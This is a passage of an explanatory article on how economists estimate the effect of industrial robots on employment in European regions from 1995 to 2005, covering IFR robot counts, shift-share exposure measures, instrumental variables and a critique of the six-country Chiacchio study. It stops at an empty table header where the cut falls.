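# Industrial robots and employment in European regions, 1995 to 2005: estimates for manufacturing and other sectors

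## What are industrial robots, and where did Europe use them?

Industrial robots are programmable machine arms that weld, lift, paint and assemble goods in factories. European manufacturers, especially carmakers, installed them in growing numbers from the mid-1990s, and economists have since studied whether regions with more robots lost jobs as a result. They compare whole regions because a robot can remove work in one plant but add work at a nearby supplier or shop, which a study of the plant alone would miss.

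The estimates for 1995 to 2005 are small and unstable. They are more often negative than positive, and the losses are clearer in manufacturing than in total employment. Antón, Klenert and colleagues (2020), in *The labour market impact of robotisation in Europe*, found mostly small negative effects for that decade and mostly positive ones for the next, but they warn that even the sign can depend on how they set up the calculation. Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018), in *The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages*, found a firmer negative effect in six countries between 1995 and 2007, where one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. Chen and Frey (2021), in *Automation and Adjustment in Europe*, studied nine countries separately and estimated that robots reduced manufacturing employment in all of them, though some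 of those estimates are imprecise. They found significant losses in total employment only in Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom.

Three of the researchers behind the study by Antón and colleagues report a contrary finding in a column on the economics site VoxEU. In industry-level data for 14 European countries from 1995 to 2015, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with 1.3 percent more employment. The researchers do not claim that the robots caused the increase.

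### What the machines did

The International Organization for Standardization defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", for use in industrial automation. Müller (2025) explains the terms in *World Robotics 2025*. An axis is a direction in which the robot's arm can slide or turn. "Automatically controlled" means that the arm follows a task program, a stored set of instructions for its movements, without anyone steering it by joystick or buttons. "Reprogrammable" means that engineers can change those movements without altering the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means that they can adapt the arm to a different job with some physical alteration.

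Industrial robots are a narrow class of machine that excludes lifts, conveyors and weaving machines. It also excludes "dedicated" robots, which are part of one special machine and controlled by it, such as equipment that only loads a particular machine tool. A factory could therefore automate a good deal without adding any robots to the statistics.

Most robots in European plants handled materials, welded, assembled parts, sprayed paint or applied glue. Handling robots feed parts into machines that cut or press them, take the parts out again or stack them on pallets. Welding robots join metal along a seam or at single points (spot welding, the usual method for car bodies). Spot welding was still the most common use of robots in Britain in 2004, according to the *UK robotic installations statistics for 2004*, which come from the annual survey of the British Automation and Robotics Association.

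These were programmed machines, not artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Chiacchio and colleagues present their study partly as evidence about AI, but the robots they counted repeated movements that an engineer had set in advance. In *Not so disruptive yet*, Fernandez-Macias, Klenert and Antón (2021) argue that the robots widely used in manufacturing are not fundamentally different from earlier automation in their capacity to replace labour. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) that AI has since begun to widen what factory robots can do, but that has little bearing on the robots used between 1995 and 2005.

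### How the robots were counted

Nearly all the research uses the database of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association. The IFR asks robot suppliers how many units they installed each year, by country, customer industry and application. It checks their answers against figures from national robotics associations and uses those figures to fill gaps. Data collection was weaker from 1995 to 2005. Müller notes that before 2004 the figures for Germany, France, Italy, Spain and several other countries came only from the national associations, and that suppliers began to report by country, industry and application in 2005.

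The IFR counts are national. They contain no regional figures, so researchers have to assign robots to regions from each region's mix of industries.

Suppliers know how many robots they sold but not how many are still running, so the IFR estimates the stock in use by assuming that every robot works for exactly 12 years. Firms installed 21,744 robots in Britain from 1978 to 2004, but the 12-year rule puts the 2004 stock at 14,176, about a third lower. A pilot study with robot manufacturers in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate. If so, the official stock leaves out some robots that were still in use.

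A larger difficulty is that many robots in the data are not classified by industry. Chiacchio and colleagues could not assign around 30 percent of their robots to an industry. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, report a similar average for Western and Northern Europe, 27.9 percent between 1993 and 2019. They also show that the unclassified share has dropped sharply since 2005, so the problem is worst in the early years. In Denmark, more than half of all robots were unclassified before 2000. Researchers usually spread the unclassified robots across industries in proportion to the classified ones. If carmakers own half of the robots with a known industry, researchers assign them half of the rest. Nobody can check whether this is right, and such errors are one reason why the estimates differ.

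Jurkat and colleagues list other limits. Only eight countries (Germany, Spain, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Norway) have industry figures for the whole period since 1993. The data omit robots that a manufacturer built for its own use, and they count every robot as one unit, whatever its size, quality or age. Jurkat and colleagues still consider the database the only reliable source for comparing many countries over a long period.

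### How many robots, and at what price

Chiacchio and colleagues calculated that Europe had about 0.6 industrial robots per thousand workers in 1995, and the United States about 0.4. The American figure is rough because the IFR did not separate the United States from Canada and Mexico until 2011. European purchases kept rising for some years after 1995. A 2003 notice in the journal *Industrial Robot*, *2001: EU robot sales reach record levels*, put sales in the European Union at 30,500 units in 2001.

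By 2003 there were close to 250,000 robots in the Union and about 112,000 in North America, as New Atlas reported from a survey by the IFR and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. For comparison, the Union passed 700,000 in 2025, with a different membership, as the International Federation of Robotics (2026) announced in *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units*. The *IFR/UNECE 2004 World Robotics survey* gives these national figures for 2003:

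| Country | Robots in use | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 112,700 | 148 |
| Italy | 50,000 | 116 |
| France | 26,000 | 50 to 80 |
| Spain | 20,000 | 50 to 80 |
| United Kingdom | 14,000 | about 40 |

The last column divides robots by manufacturing employees only. Most of the regional studies divide by all workers, including those in shops and hospitals, which gives much lower numbers. On that measure, Chen and Frey put Germany at around 1.5 robots per thousand workers in 1995 and above 4 in 2007, while Britain rose from 0.34 to 0.6. Chiacchio and colleagues put Germany at about 4.5 in 2007 and France at about half that.

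The car industry accounts for much of the difference in robot use between countries. About 99 percent of robots in the main European economies were in manufacturing, and the car industry alone had 52 percent of all installed robots in 2007. UN News (2004) reported from the same survey that Germany and Italy had one robot for every ten car workers. Carmakers' purchases also varied from year to year. Carmakers in Britain installed 458 robots in 2004, 79 percent fewer than the year before.

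Robots were also becoming cheaper. Chiacchio and colleagues calculate that prices fell by more than 50 percent between 1990 and 2007. Adjusted for quality, they fell by more than 80 percent, because a robot new to the market in 2007 was about three times as efficient as one from 1990. The published price series ends in 2005, so the researchers projected the last two years themselves. The total cost of a working system probably fell by less, because the price figures exclude computers, software and surrounding equipment. According to Jurkat and colleagues, the robot arm accounts for only about a third of that cost.

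### Employment rates and sectors

The regional studies mostly measure jobs with the employment rate, which is the number of employed people divided by a population. Chiacchio and colleagues use everyone over 15, and on average 45 percent of that group had work in 1995. Antón and colleagues use the working-age population, and their average for the same year is 57.9 percent. Much of the gap comes from including retired people in the first population, although the two studies also cover different countries. The standard labour force surveys count people as employed if they worked for at least one hour in the survey week or were only temporarily away from a job, so the rate would not change if robots reduced everyone's hours but left everyone in work.

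Changes in the employment rate are measured in percentage points. A fall from 45.0 to 44.8 percent is 0.2 percentage points, which means 0.44 percent fewer people in work. In a region with a million inhabitants over 15, that is 2,000 people.

A sector employment rate is the number of people employed in one sector, such as manufacturing, divided by the whole population, not by the number of workers. The sector rates therefore add up to the total employment rate. If manufacturing employs 12 of every 100 people and all other sectors employ 46, the total rate is 58 percent. If manufacturing falls to 11 and the rest rises to 47, the total is still 58 percent, and a study of the total alone would show no effect.

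Manufacturing means factory production only, while Antón and colleagues report results for industry in a broad sense, which also includes mining, utilities and construction. This broad sector employed 16.2 percent of the working-age population in their regions in 1995. The average for 2005 was 17.3 percent, but it covers 187 regions instead of 129 because the European Union had admitted new members, so it does not show that industry grew in the original regions. Including construction also makes the results harder to interpret, because builders used hardly any robots and a building boom could hide the loss of factory jobs.

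### How robots can lower or raise employment

Robots both reduce and increase employment. In a hypothetical region, car plants employ 5 percent of all workers, and people perform 80 percent of the tasks in making a car. If the plants buy welding robots and the human share of tasks drops to 72 percent, they need a tenth fewer workers to build the same number of cars, a reduction equal to 0.5 percent of the region's employment. Economists call this loss of jobs to robots the displacement effect.

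Cars have also become cheaper to make. If the plants cut their prices and sell more, they need more people for tasks that robots cannot do, such as final inspection. Cheaper production also leaves buyers and owners with more money to spend on other things. The productivity effect includes both the plants' extra hiring and this extra spending, which reaches firms that never bought a robot. A change in employment in sectors or places that did not adopt robots is called a spillover. Spillovers can also be negative. Welders who lose their jobs eat out less, so cafés near the plant may let staff go.

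Chiacchio and colleagues write these forces as one equation, from a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built for the United States. The proportional change in a region's demand for labour, L, is

d ln L = − Σ ℓᵢ · dMᵢ / (1 − Mᵢ) − σ Σ ℓᵢ · d ln Pᵢ + d ln Y

Here ℓᵢ is the share of the region's workers in industry i, Mᵢ is the share of that industry's tasks that robots can do, Pᵢ is the price of its product, Y is the region's total output, and σ measures how readily buyers switch to goods that have become cheaper. The first term is displacement, which in the example is 0.05 × 0.08 / 0.80, or 0.5 percent. The second term is positive when prices fall, because two minus signs cancel. The third is the rise in demand across all industries as output grows.

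In theory, robots could either raise or lower employment. In the full model, the gains depend on how much money a robot saves compared with the worker it replaces. A robot that is only slightly cheaper than the worker displaces as many people as a very cheap one, but it produces almost no savings to pass on in lower prices or to spend elsewhere.

### Other pressures on manufacturing

According to the VoxEU column, manufacturing's share of European employment has been falling since the 1970s, about two decades before robots spread widely. Factories were raising output per worker in many ways besides using robots, and firms were moving parts of their production abroad.

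Chinese imports also put pressure on manufacturing jobs in this period. Chiacchio and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Clément Malgouyres that Chinese competition accounts for around 13 percent of the fall in French manufacturing employment. Chen and Frey found that Chinese imports reduced manufacturing jobs in Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom but increased them in some Nordic countries, notably Finland.

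The effect of robots is hard to isolate because regions with many factories tended to have both more robots and more jobs exposed to foreign competition and the long decline of manufacturing. Anyone who simply compared such a region with a tourist coast would wrongly attribute the effects of all three to robots.

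## How is the effect of robots on a region measured?

The regional studies compare employment changes in regions that gained many robots with those in regions that gained few. The robot counts are national, so each region's figure has to be calculated from them, which causes several of the method's weaknesses.

### From national counts to a regional figure

Suppose a country's carmakers employed 500,000 people in 1995 and added 15,000 robots over the next ten years. That is 30 more robots for every thousand car workers. Researchers assume that carmakers in every region added robots at this national rate, so they assign 600 robots to a region with 20,000 car workers. They do the same for every other industry, add up the results and divide by the total number of workers in the region.

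As a formula, the change in a region's robot exposure is

ΔExposureᵣ = Σⱼ (Lᵣⱼ / Lᵣ) × (ΔRⱼ / Lⱼ)

Here r is the region and j is an industry. Lᵣⱼ is the number of workers in industry j in region r at the start of the period, and Lᵣ is the region's total number of workers. ΔRⱼ is the number of robots the industry added nationwide, and Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce at the start, in thousands. Σⱼ means that the products are added up for all industries. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines a national change (the shift) with a local share of employment.

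An invented region shows how it works:

| Industry | Share of the region's workers | Robots added nationally per thousand workers in the industry | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10% | 30 | 3.0 |
| Other manufacturing | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Services | 70% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole region | 100% | | 3.4 |

The region's exposure rises by 3.4 robots per thousand workers. Car plants employ a third of its factory workers but account for almost nine tenths of the increase. In a region with no car plants and 30 percent of its workers in other manufacturing, exposure would rise by only 0.6.

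The employment shares come from the start of the period because any jobs that robots had removed would alter later shares and therefore change the measure of robots.

Chen and Frey point out that the number of robots in each region is predicted rather than counted. The calculation treats a region whose car workers sew seat covers the same as one where they weld bodies. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) found some indirect support for this assumption in the United States, where areas with higher calculated exposure also had more robot integrators, the firms that install and program the machines.

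A variant of the formula subtracts the robots that an industry would have added simply because it was growing:

adjusted increase = ΔRⱼ / Lⱼ − gⱼ × (Rⱼ / Lⱼ)

Rⱼ is the number of robots in the industry at the start, and gⱼ is the growth of its output. If the carmakers began with 20 robots per thousand workers and raised their output by 25 percent, they would have needed 5 more robots per thousand workers to keep pace with output. Subtracting these 5 from the increase of 30 leaves an adjusted increase of 25, so the region's exposure rises by 2.9 instead of 3.4.

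Acemoglu and Restrepo make this adjustment, as do Chen and Frey, but Antón and colleagues leave it out to keep the calculation simple. The adjustment usually makes little difference, because most industries had few robots at the start. In the European data that Acemoglu and Restrepo used for 1993 to 2007, the unadjusted rise in robots per worker accounts for 96 percent of the variation between industries in the adjusted measure. The exception is electronics, which already had many robots in 1993 and grew quickly afterwards.

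### The model behind the formula

Acemoglu and Restrepo derived this measure from their task model, which Chiacchio and colleagues also use. The model assumes that an industry needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so extra welding cannot replace a car's final inspection. In the model, firms use robots for every task that robots can do more cheaply than workers.

The model then traces what happens to employment once wages, prices and output have adjusted. In simplified form, the proportional change in a region's employment is

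d ln L = (− a + b × π − c) × change in exposure

The letter a stands for the displacement effect. The productivity effect is b × π, where π is the proportion by which a robot costs less than a worker for the same task. The letter c stands for an income effect, which arises because people who become richer may choose to work less.

All three forces multiply the same exposure figure, so a regression of employment on exposure estimates only their combined effect. An estimate of zero could mean that robots displaced nobody, or that they displaced many people and created as many jobs elsewhere in the region.

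Researchers cannot directly observe how much the range of tasks that robots can do has grown. In the model, this growth is equivalent to the rise in robots per worker after adjusting for output, so the formula includes that adjustment. The simple version of the model assumes that no industry starts with any automated tasks. This was not true of Europe in 1995, but Acemoglu and Restrepo report similar effects without that assumption.

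The model also separates robots from other investment. Adding ordinary machinery, or improving robots for tasks that firms have already automated, takes no further tasks from workers, so in the model it always raises employment and wages. This is one reason the regional studies treat computers separately from robots.

### Comparing changes in employment

The basic regression is

ΔEᵣ = α + β × ΔExposureᵣ + γ × Xᵣ + εᵣ

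ΔEᵣ is the change in the region's employment rate, in percentage points. α is the change common to all regions, Xᵣ represents the control variables, γ represents their effects, and εᵣ is the unexplained part. The number of interest is β, the change in the employment rate associated with one more robot per thousand workers. If β is −0.16, the invented region's employment rate ends up 0.54 percentage points lower than that of an otherwise identical region with no new robots. The standard way to estimate β is ordinary least squares (OLS), which chooses the values of α, β and γ that minimize the sum of the squared εᵣ.

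The studies compare two years that are far apart, such as 1995 and 2005, a method known as long differences. Antón and colleagues chose it because the data on robot stocks contain errors. If a region adds 0.1 robots per thousand workers in a year and the figure is off by 0.1, the error is as large as the change. Over ten years at that rate, the region adds 1.0, and the same error is only a tenth of the change. Using changes also removes the influence of anything about a region that stays the same, such as its distance from a port.

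This method has the disadvantage of giving only one observation per region and ignoring when events happened within the decade. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also split their period in two, at 2000. Car plants in their data added robots faster after 2000, so if robots reduced employment, it should have worsened more in car regions in those years. With two periods per area, they can also allow each area to have its own steady trend.

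Employment data are not always available for the years in which the robot data begin and end. Chen and Frey measured robots over the 14 years from 1993 to 2007, but their British employment figures are for 1991, 2001 and 2007. To estimate the change in employment over 14 years, they added 80 percent of the change from 1991 to 2001, which represents eight years, to the whole change from 2001 to 2007.

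Most studies that pool several countries also allow for national differences. Jestl (2022), in *Industrial Robots, and Information and Communication Technology*, gives each of 23 countries its own constant, so that German regions, for example, are compared only with other German regions. Without these constants, a boom in a country with few robots would look like evidence that robots destroy jobs. Antón and colleagues use constants for groups of countries, such as the Nordic or Mediterranean ones, because some countries consist of a single region. Chiacchio and colleagues use one constant for Germany, France, Finland and Sweden together, and check their results with a separate constant for each country.

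### What the controls do

Regions with many robots also differed from others in other ways, some of which the control variables account for. The share of workers in manufacturing at the start of the period is an especially important control, because factory employment was declining for reasons other than robots. With this control, the regression in effect compares the invented region with one that also has 30 percent of its workers in manufacturing but has no car plants. Much of the remaining difference between regions is whether their factories make cars or other things.

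Even that comparison can mislead if industries with few robots were losing jobs for other reasons. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for textiles, paper and printing, which used few robots but lost many jobs to imports and digital media. Without this control, their estimates of the effect on employment are about 30 percent smaller, because some areas with few robots were also losing jobs.

Researchers measure a region's exposure to Chinese imports and to computers with the same shift-share formula, replacing the rise in robots in each industry with the rise in Chinese imports or in the value of computer and telecommunications equipment. The control for imports matters because areas more exposed to robots were generally more exposed to Chinese imports as well, as Chen and Frey found. Several studies also include an index of how easily firms could move the region's initial jobs abroad and another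 of how routine those jobs were, because firms could have automated routine work with ordinary software.

Adding more controls does not always improve an estimate. If a firm buys computers to run its robots, holding computers constant removes part of the effect of the robots. Antón and colleagues warn that computer capital and Chinese imports may depend on conditions in the region, so they report results with and without these controls. The capital data are also missing for many countries. Including these data sometimes leaves fewer than ten countries in the sample, which can itself change the estimate.

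Researchers can check whether the exposed regions were already losing jobs before the robots arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such pattern in the United States between 1970 and 1990. This check is harder for a large group of European countries because the labour force survey that Antón and colleagues use has no usable data for most of them before 1995.

### Robots in other countries as an instrument

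Even with controls, changes in employment could have caused firms to buy robots. Chiacchio and colleagues note that firms have more reason to buy them where wages are rising and the workforce is growing slowly. A local recession in a city with many car plants could also reduce robot purchases by the whole national car industry. If thriving industries bought the most robots, ordinary least squares (OLS) estimates would understate the harm robots did to employment. Jestl finds a bias in this direction.

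The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is a quantity that helps to predict how many robots a region gained but has no other connection with employment there. The regional studies use robot adoption in other countries as the instrument, in a procedure called two-stage least squares. Researchers first recalculate each region's exposure, keeping its own employment shares but replacing the home country's increase in robots per worker in each industry with the foreign increase. They use the result to predict the region's actual exposure, and then regress the change in employment on the predicted exposure.

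If carmakers in both Germany and South Korea bought many robots, the likely cause is that welding robots had become better and cheaper everywhere. The prediction includes purchases that share this common cause and excludes those with purely German causes.

Foreign robot adoption can serve as an instrument for exposure at home only if it meets two conditions. It must predict that exposure well, which researchers check with an F-statistic. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 10 suggests that the instrument is weak. Foreign adoption must also have no link to employment in the region except through robots, which no statistical test can fully establish. For example, a fall in demand for cars across Europe could push British and German carmakers to automate at the same time, and it would also directly reduce employment in German car regions.

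The studies chose different countries for the instrument:

| Study | Regions studied | Countries that supply the foreign robot figures | Year of the local employment shares in the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiacchio and colleagues | Six European Union countries | Britain and Denmark | 1995 |
| Antón and colleagues | Up to 28 European countries | South Korea | Start of each period |
| Jestl | 23 European countries | United States | 1995 |
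| Chen and Frey | Nine European countries, each on its own | Seven other European countries | An earlier decade where data exist |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | United States | Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden | 1970 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo chose countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, so that the foreign figures would reflect advances in technology. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its robot purchases might be a poor guide to American ones. Chiacchio and colleagues chose Britain and Denmark, which does not follow this logic because Britain had few robots. They had to multiply the two countries' combined robot density by 3.6 to match that of the six countries they studied, although the trends then looked similar. They also concede that a shock common to Europe could have affected automation in both groups.

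A second instrument is the strictness of each country's laws on dismissing workers. This choice is hard to defend, because strict laws could encourage firms to buy robots instead of hiring, or discourage them because they could not dismiss the workers whom the robots replaced. Antón and colleagues object that such laws may also affect the labour market directly. The laws differ only between countries, so the instrument has just six values and cannot explain why one German region gained more robots than another. The two studies also report opposite results for the Hansen test, which checks whether several instruments are consistent with one another. Chiacchio and colleagues write that the test rejects the instruments, which may be a slip, while Antón and colleagues write that the instruments pass.

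South Korea was a leader in robotics and was sheltered from most shocks particular to Europe. Antón and colleagues report F-statistics of 26 to 29 in their basic estimates for 1995 to 2005, but only 6 to 8 for the next decade. They get the same results for the first decade with robot figures from Sweden, so their findings for those years do not seem to depend on the choice of country. But Korean firms compete with European ones, and a Korean carmaker that automates could take sales from a European plant. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered this problem for the United States and found similar effects after allowing for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea.

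The United States is also distant from European shocks, but its robot figures have no breakdown by industry before 2004. They therefore suit Jestl's study of 2001 to 2016 better than a study of the decade from 1995. Jestl gets similar results using South Korean figures.

Other European countries have full data from the 1990s and similar industries. The drawback is that neighbours that trade heavily with each other also share recessions and competitors. A close neighbour also may not be a good predictor. In one set of French estimates by Chen and Frey, with about 20 regions, the F-statistic is only 1.85.

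The year in which the employment shares are measured also matters. If a region's car industry was having an unusually good year in 1995, the industry's share would be too high and employment would probably fall later, whether or not the region adopted robots. Shares from an earlier decade reduce this risk, but they were not available for the studies that pool many European countries, because the comparable data begin in 1995.

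### From percentage points to jobs

A coefficient in percentage points is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into jobs per robot:

jobs per robot = (size of β / 100) × (1,000 / e)

Here e is the share of the population with a job, written as a decimal. In Chiacchio and colleagues' table of averages, 48 percent of people over 15 were employed in 1995 (45 percent in their text). At that rate, 1,000 workers correspond to about 2,083 people. One more robot per thousand workers is one more robot for every 2,083 people, and a fall of 0.16 percentage points in their employment rate is about 3.3 jobs. At 45 percent, it would be about 3.6 jobs.

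The same coefficient means fewer lost jobs if the study uses only the working-age population. If 58 percent of that group is employed, 1,000 workers correspond to about 1,724 people of working age, and a fall of 0.16 percentage points in their employment rate is a loss of about 2.8 jobs.

The figure of 3.3 jobs is the net change in employment across the whole region, including spillovers, so it does not mean that one robot took over the work of 3.3 people.

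The conversion also assumes that the population stays the same. If people who lose their jobs move away, the fall in the employment rate understates the number of jobs lost. In some of Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, about a quarter of the fall in American employment came from a smaller population, although they could not measure migration precisely. Antón and colleagues consider this a minor problem in Europe because relatively few people move between regions.

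### Effects shared by the whole country

The regression compares regions with one another, so it cannot detect an effect that is the same everywhere. Suppose robots make cars cheaper, and people across the country spend the savings on other things. Employment then rises by 0.3 percentage points in a region without robots. In an equally large region whose exposure rose by 3.4, job losses in car plants exceed the same gain, and employment falls by 0.2 points.

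The difference between the regions is 0.5 points, which gives a β of about −0.15. Yet employment in the two regions together rose by 0.05 points. α absorbs this shared gain, along with every other national change. A negative β therefore shows that exposed regions did worse than others, not whether the country lost jobs.

Comparing regions can also understate the job losses that robots cause. This happens when an automated plant takes sales from an older plant in another region, which then loses jobs because of robots it does not have.

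A national estimate needs further assumptions about how regions affect each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their model to include trade between areas and assumed, among other things, that robots cut costs by 30 percent and that one robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. They estimated a national loss about half the size of the local one, and they advise more caution in interpreting the national figure. Some gains may not appear locally because many of those who profited lived elsewhere. Consistent with this, they found that robots reduced wage income in exposed areas but had no significant effect on income from other sources.

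### Why the margins of error can be too narrow

Every estimate has a standard error, which measures how far it might be off by chance. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. In shift-share studies, the ordinary formulas can understate the standard error.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, demonstrated the problem with a placebo test that combined real labour market data from American areas with randomly generated industry changes. These changes could not have affected anyone's job, so a sound test at the 5 percent level should find an effect in about 5 percent of trials, but the usual tests found one in up to 55 percent.

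Regions with similar industries do well or badly together. A popular new car model or a strike in the car industry, for example, can affect car-making regions at opposite ends of a country. Ordinary formulas for statistical uncertainty treat these regions as independent, or allow only for links between neighbours. Chiacchio and colleagues have 116 regions but only 18 industries, so the exposure figures for all regions in a country combine the same 18 national numbers.

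Adão and colleagues propose a different formula for the standard error that allows for any pattern of links between regions. In well-known applications, it can produce much wider margins of error. The economists Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel suggest converting the regional regression into an equivalent one with one observation per industry, so that the margin of error depends on the number of industries instead of the number of regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their standard errors with this procedure and found no systematic difference. They think their controls had already captured the most important industry shocks.

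Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift take another approach, which assumes that local employment shares are unrelated to other causes of job losses. If that is true, the problem with standard errors does not arise, as *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) explains. The assumption is demanding because it means that car regions had no reason other than robots to fare differently from the rest. The three economists therefore recommend calculating how much each industry contributes to the final estimate, known as its Rotemberg weight, and closely examining the most influential industries.

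In the main American estimates, the car industry has a weight of 50 to 90 percent. Anything else that happened in those years to regions that make cars could therefore distort the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by estimating the effects of robots in car plants and in other industries separately, and found similar effects.

The European studies group regions by geography when calculating their main standard errors. Jestl groups them into larger regions, and Chen and Frey do the same within each country. Chiacchio and colleagues group them by country, but six groups are too few for the usual formula. They therefore re-estimate the regression 1,000 times, each time multiplying the unexplained part of each country's data by random weights, and use the spread of the results to judge significance. This method accounts for the small number of countries, but it does not allow for a shock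 that hits car regions in several countries at once.

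## What did the six-country study of 1995 to 2007 find?

Chiacchio and colleagues studied 116 regions in Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and concluded that robots reduced employment there between 1995 and 2007. These are NUTS 2 regions, the European Union's middle-sized statistical units, such as Spain's autonomous communities. The six countries accounted for 85.5 percent of the Union's robot market in 2007. The study ends in 2007 partly because the industry classification in its data changed afterwards, and partly because the financial crisis would have made the effect of robots harder to isolate.

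The study divides the population over 15 in each region by sex, three age bands and three levels of education. This gives 18 groups per region and 2,088 possible observations, each the change in one group's employment rate. The split matters most for the wage estimates, because a region's average wage rises when it gains graduates, even if nobody gets a pay rise. It adds less to the employment estimates than one might expect from the number of observations, because all 18 groups in a region have the same robot exposure.

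Missing data also reduced the sample to 1,129 observations in the regression with all the controls. When the researchers repeated this regression with one observation per region, they had complete data for 75 regions, so the main regression probably also uses data from about 75 regions instead of 116.

### The headline estimate

Without an instrument, the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers depends on the controls. The researchers added them step by step:

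| Controls added at each step | Effect on the employment rate, in percentage points | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.45 (not significant) | 1,382 |
| One constant for Finland, France, Germany and Sweden | −0.31 | 1,382 |
| Population, working-age share, education | −0.16 | 1,308 |
| Share of workers in manufacturing | −0.16 | 1,292 |
| Routine work, offshoring, imports | −0.27 | 1,129 |
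| Computer and telecommunications equipment | −0.26 | 1,129 |

The jump from −0.16 to −0.27 may not come from the new controls alone, because the sample lost 163 observations at the same step.

The estimates with instruments are −0.16 and −0.20. The headline range of 0.16 to 0.20 points comes from these two figures and is not a margin of error. Both estimates combine British and Danish robot adoption with the strictness of dismissal laws. The first uses strictness in 1990 and has a 90 percent confidence interval of −0.18 to −0.11. The second uses the change in strictness between 1985 and 2007 and has a far wider interval, from −1.04 to −0.02. An annex to the study repeats what appears to be the same estimate with an interval of −1.08 to 0.01, which includes zero.

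With the instruments, the estimate is closer to zero than the −0.26 from ordinary least squares. This would make sense if, as the researchers suspected, firms bought more robots where the workforce was growing slowly.

Average exposure rose by 3.25 robots per thousand workers over the 12 years. At 0.16 percentage points per additional robot per thousand workers, this implies an employment rate 0.52 points lower than in a similar region that gained no robots, or about 1.1 percent fewer people in work. The researchers give a range of 0.37 to 0.57 points. The average employment rate still rose by 4.6 points, which implies a rise of about 5.1 points without the robots, if robots had no effects common to all regions.

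*Robots, ICT and EU employment* (2018), a summary by Bruegel, the Brussels research institute that published the study, converts the result into 3.4 workers replaced per robot, compared with 6.2 in the United States. The standard conversion gives 3.3 jobs for a coefficient of 0.16 and 4.2 for 0.20, so the published figure corresponds to the lower estimate. The conversion also treats the coefficient as an average over people, but the study's tables mention no weighting of the 18 groups by size. If the groups were unweighted, a small one, such as older women with degrees, counted as much as a large one.

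### Factory robots and factory jobs

Almost all the robots were in factories, but the study does not show that the lost jobs were factory jobs. The researchers ran two kinds of test that are easy to confuse. One used a different measure of robot exposure but still looked at total employment, while the other kept the original measure and looked at employment in a single sector.

In the first test, the researchers measured exposure only in industry (mining, manufacturing and utilities). The instrumented estimate is −0.13 points, with an interval of −0.25 to −0.05. The outcome is still the employment rate of the whole region, although the researchers describe the estimate as the impact on industry. A shop assistant's lost job counts as much as a welder's, so the figure is not evidence that industry itself lost jobs.

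The researchers also call this effect smaller than the one for the whole economy, but the two coefficients use different units. Leaving out the few robots outside industry hardly changes the count, yet the average rise in exposure roughly doubles, from 3.25 to 6.44. Removing industries from the sum can only lower it, so the researchers must also have divided by fewer workers, presumably only those in industry. Multiplying each coefficient by its own average rise gives a loss of 0.84 points with the industry measure and 0.52 with the original one, so nearly the same robots appear to have reduced employment by considerably more, only because the calculation divides by a different group of workers.

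The choice of which workers to count also affects which regions seem exposed to robots. Suppose two regions have the same mix of factories, but factories employ 30 percent of workers in the first and 15 percent in the second. The first region has twice as many robots per thousand workers overall, but the same number per thousand factory workers.

In the second test, the researchers estimated the effect of robots on employment in each sector. They found no significant loss in manufacturing. The only significant effect was in wholesale and retail trade, and it must have been a loss, since they report no positive effect outside manufacturing. In contrast, Chen and Frey found losses in manufacturing in all nine of their countries, and research on Germany found that gains in other sectors made up for such losses.

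These results are hard to reconcile with the study's main estimate, that the total employment rate fell by 0.16 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers. If that estimate is right, some sectors must have lost jobs. Manufacturing may have lost jobs that the test was too imprecise to detect. The study's chart of sector estimates omits manufacturing, so readers cannot judge how wide the margin of error was.

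The loss in retail could be a spillover from factory layoffs, though the study did not find the loss of factory jobs that this would require. The result could also be a coincidence. The chart covers eight sectors and uses 90 percent intervals, so on average almost one sector would appear significant even if robots had no effect on any of them. Regions with many car plants may also have done worse for reasons unrelated to robots.

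### Which workers lost jobs

The negative effect on employment was largest for people aged 15 to 24, and smaller but still significant for those aged 25 to 54. The researchers suggest that firms moved their existing workers to other tasks and hired fewer new ones, which would match evidence from Germany. They also suggest that schools may have been slow to adapt to the new demand for skills. However, the employment rate of 15- to 24-year-olds also falls when more of them stay in education, and the estimate cannot separate that from a lack of vacancies.

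People with a medium level of education (upper secondary school but no degree) also lost jobs. Bruegel's *Digitalisation and European Welfare States*, a later book from the same institute, puts this loss at more than 0.2 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers. The finding fits the theory that machines mainly replace routine work, which people with medium education often do. The effect on people with less education was not significant. The researchers suggest that robots could not easily do these workers' tasks, and that firms had less to save by replacing them because their wages were lower.

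Robots reduced men's employment but had no significant effect on women's. Plant and machine operators and assemblers lost jobs, while technicians gained them.

The researchers think that gains for technicians may have offset losses for operators within the same sector, which could explain why they found no net loss in manufacturing. It could not explain the fall in total employment, because gains and losses that cancel out within manufacturing leave the total unchanged.

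### The study's own checks

The researchers re-estimated the effect in several ways and concluded that the checks confirmed the importance of automation. The results are more mixed than that:

| Version of the estimate | Without instruments | With instruments | 90 percent interval with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
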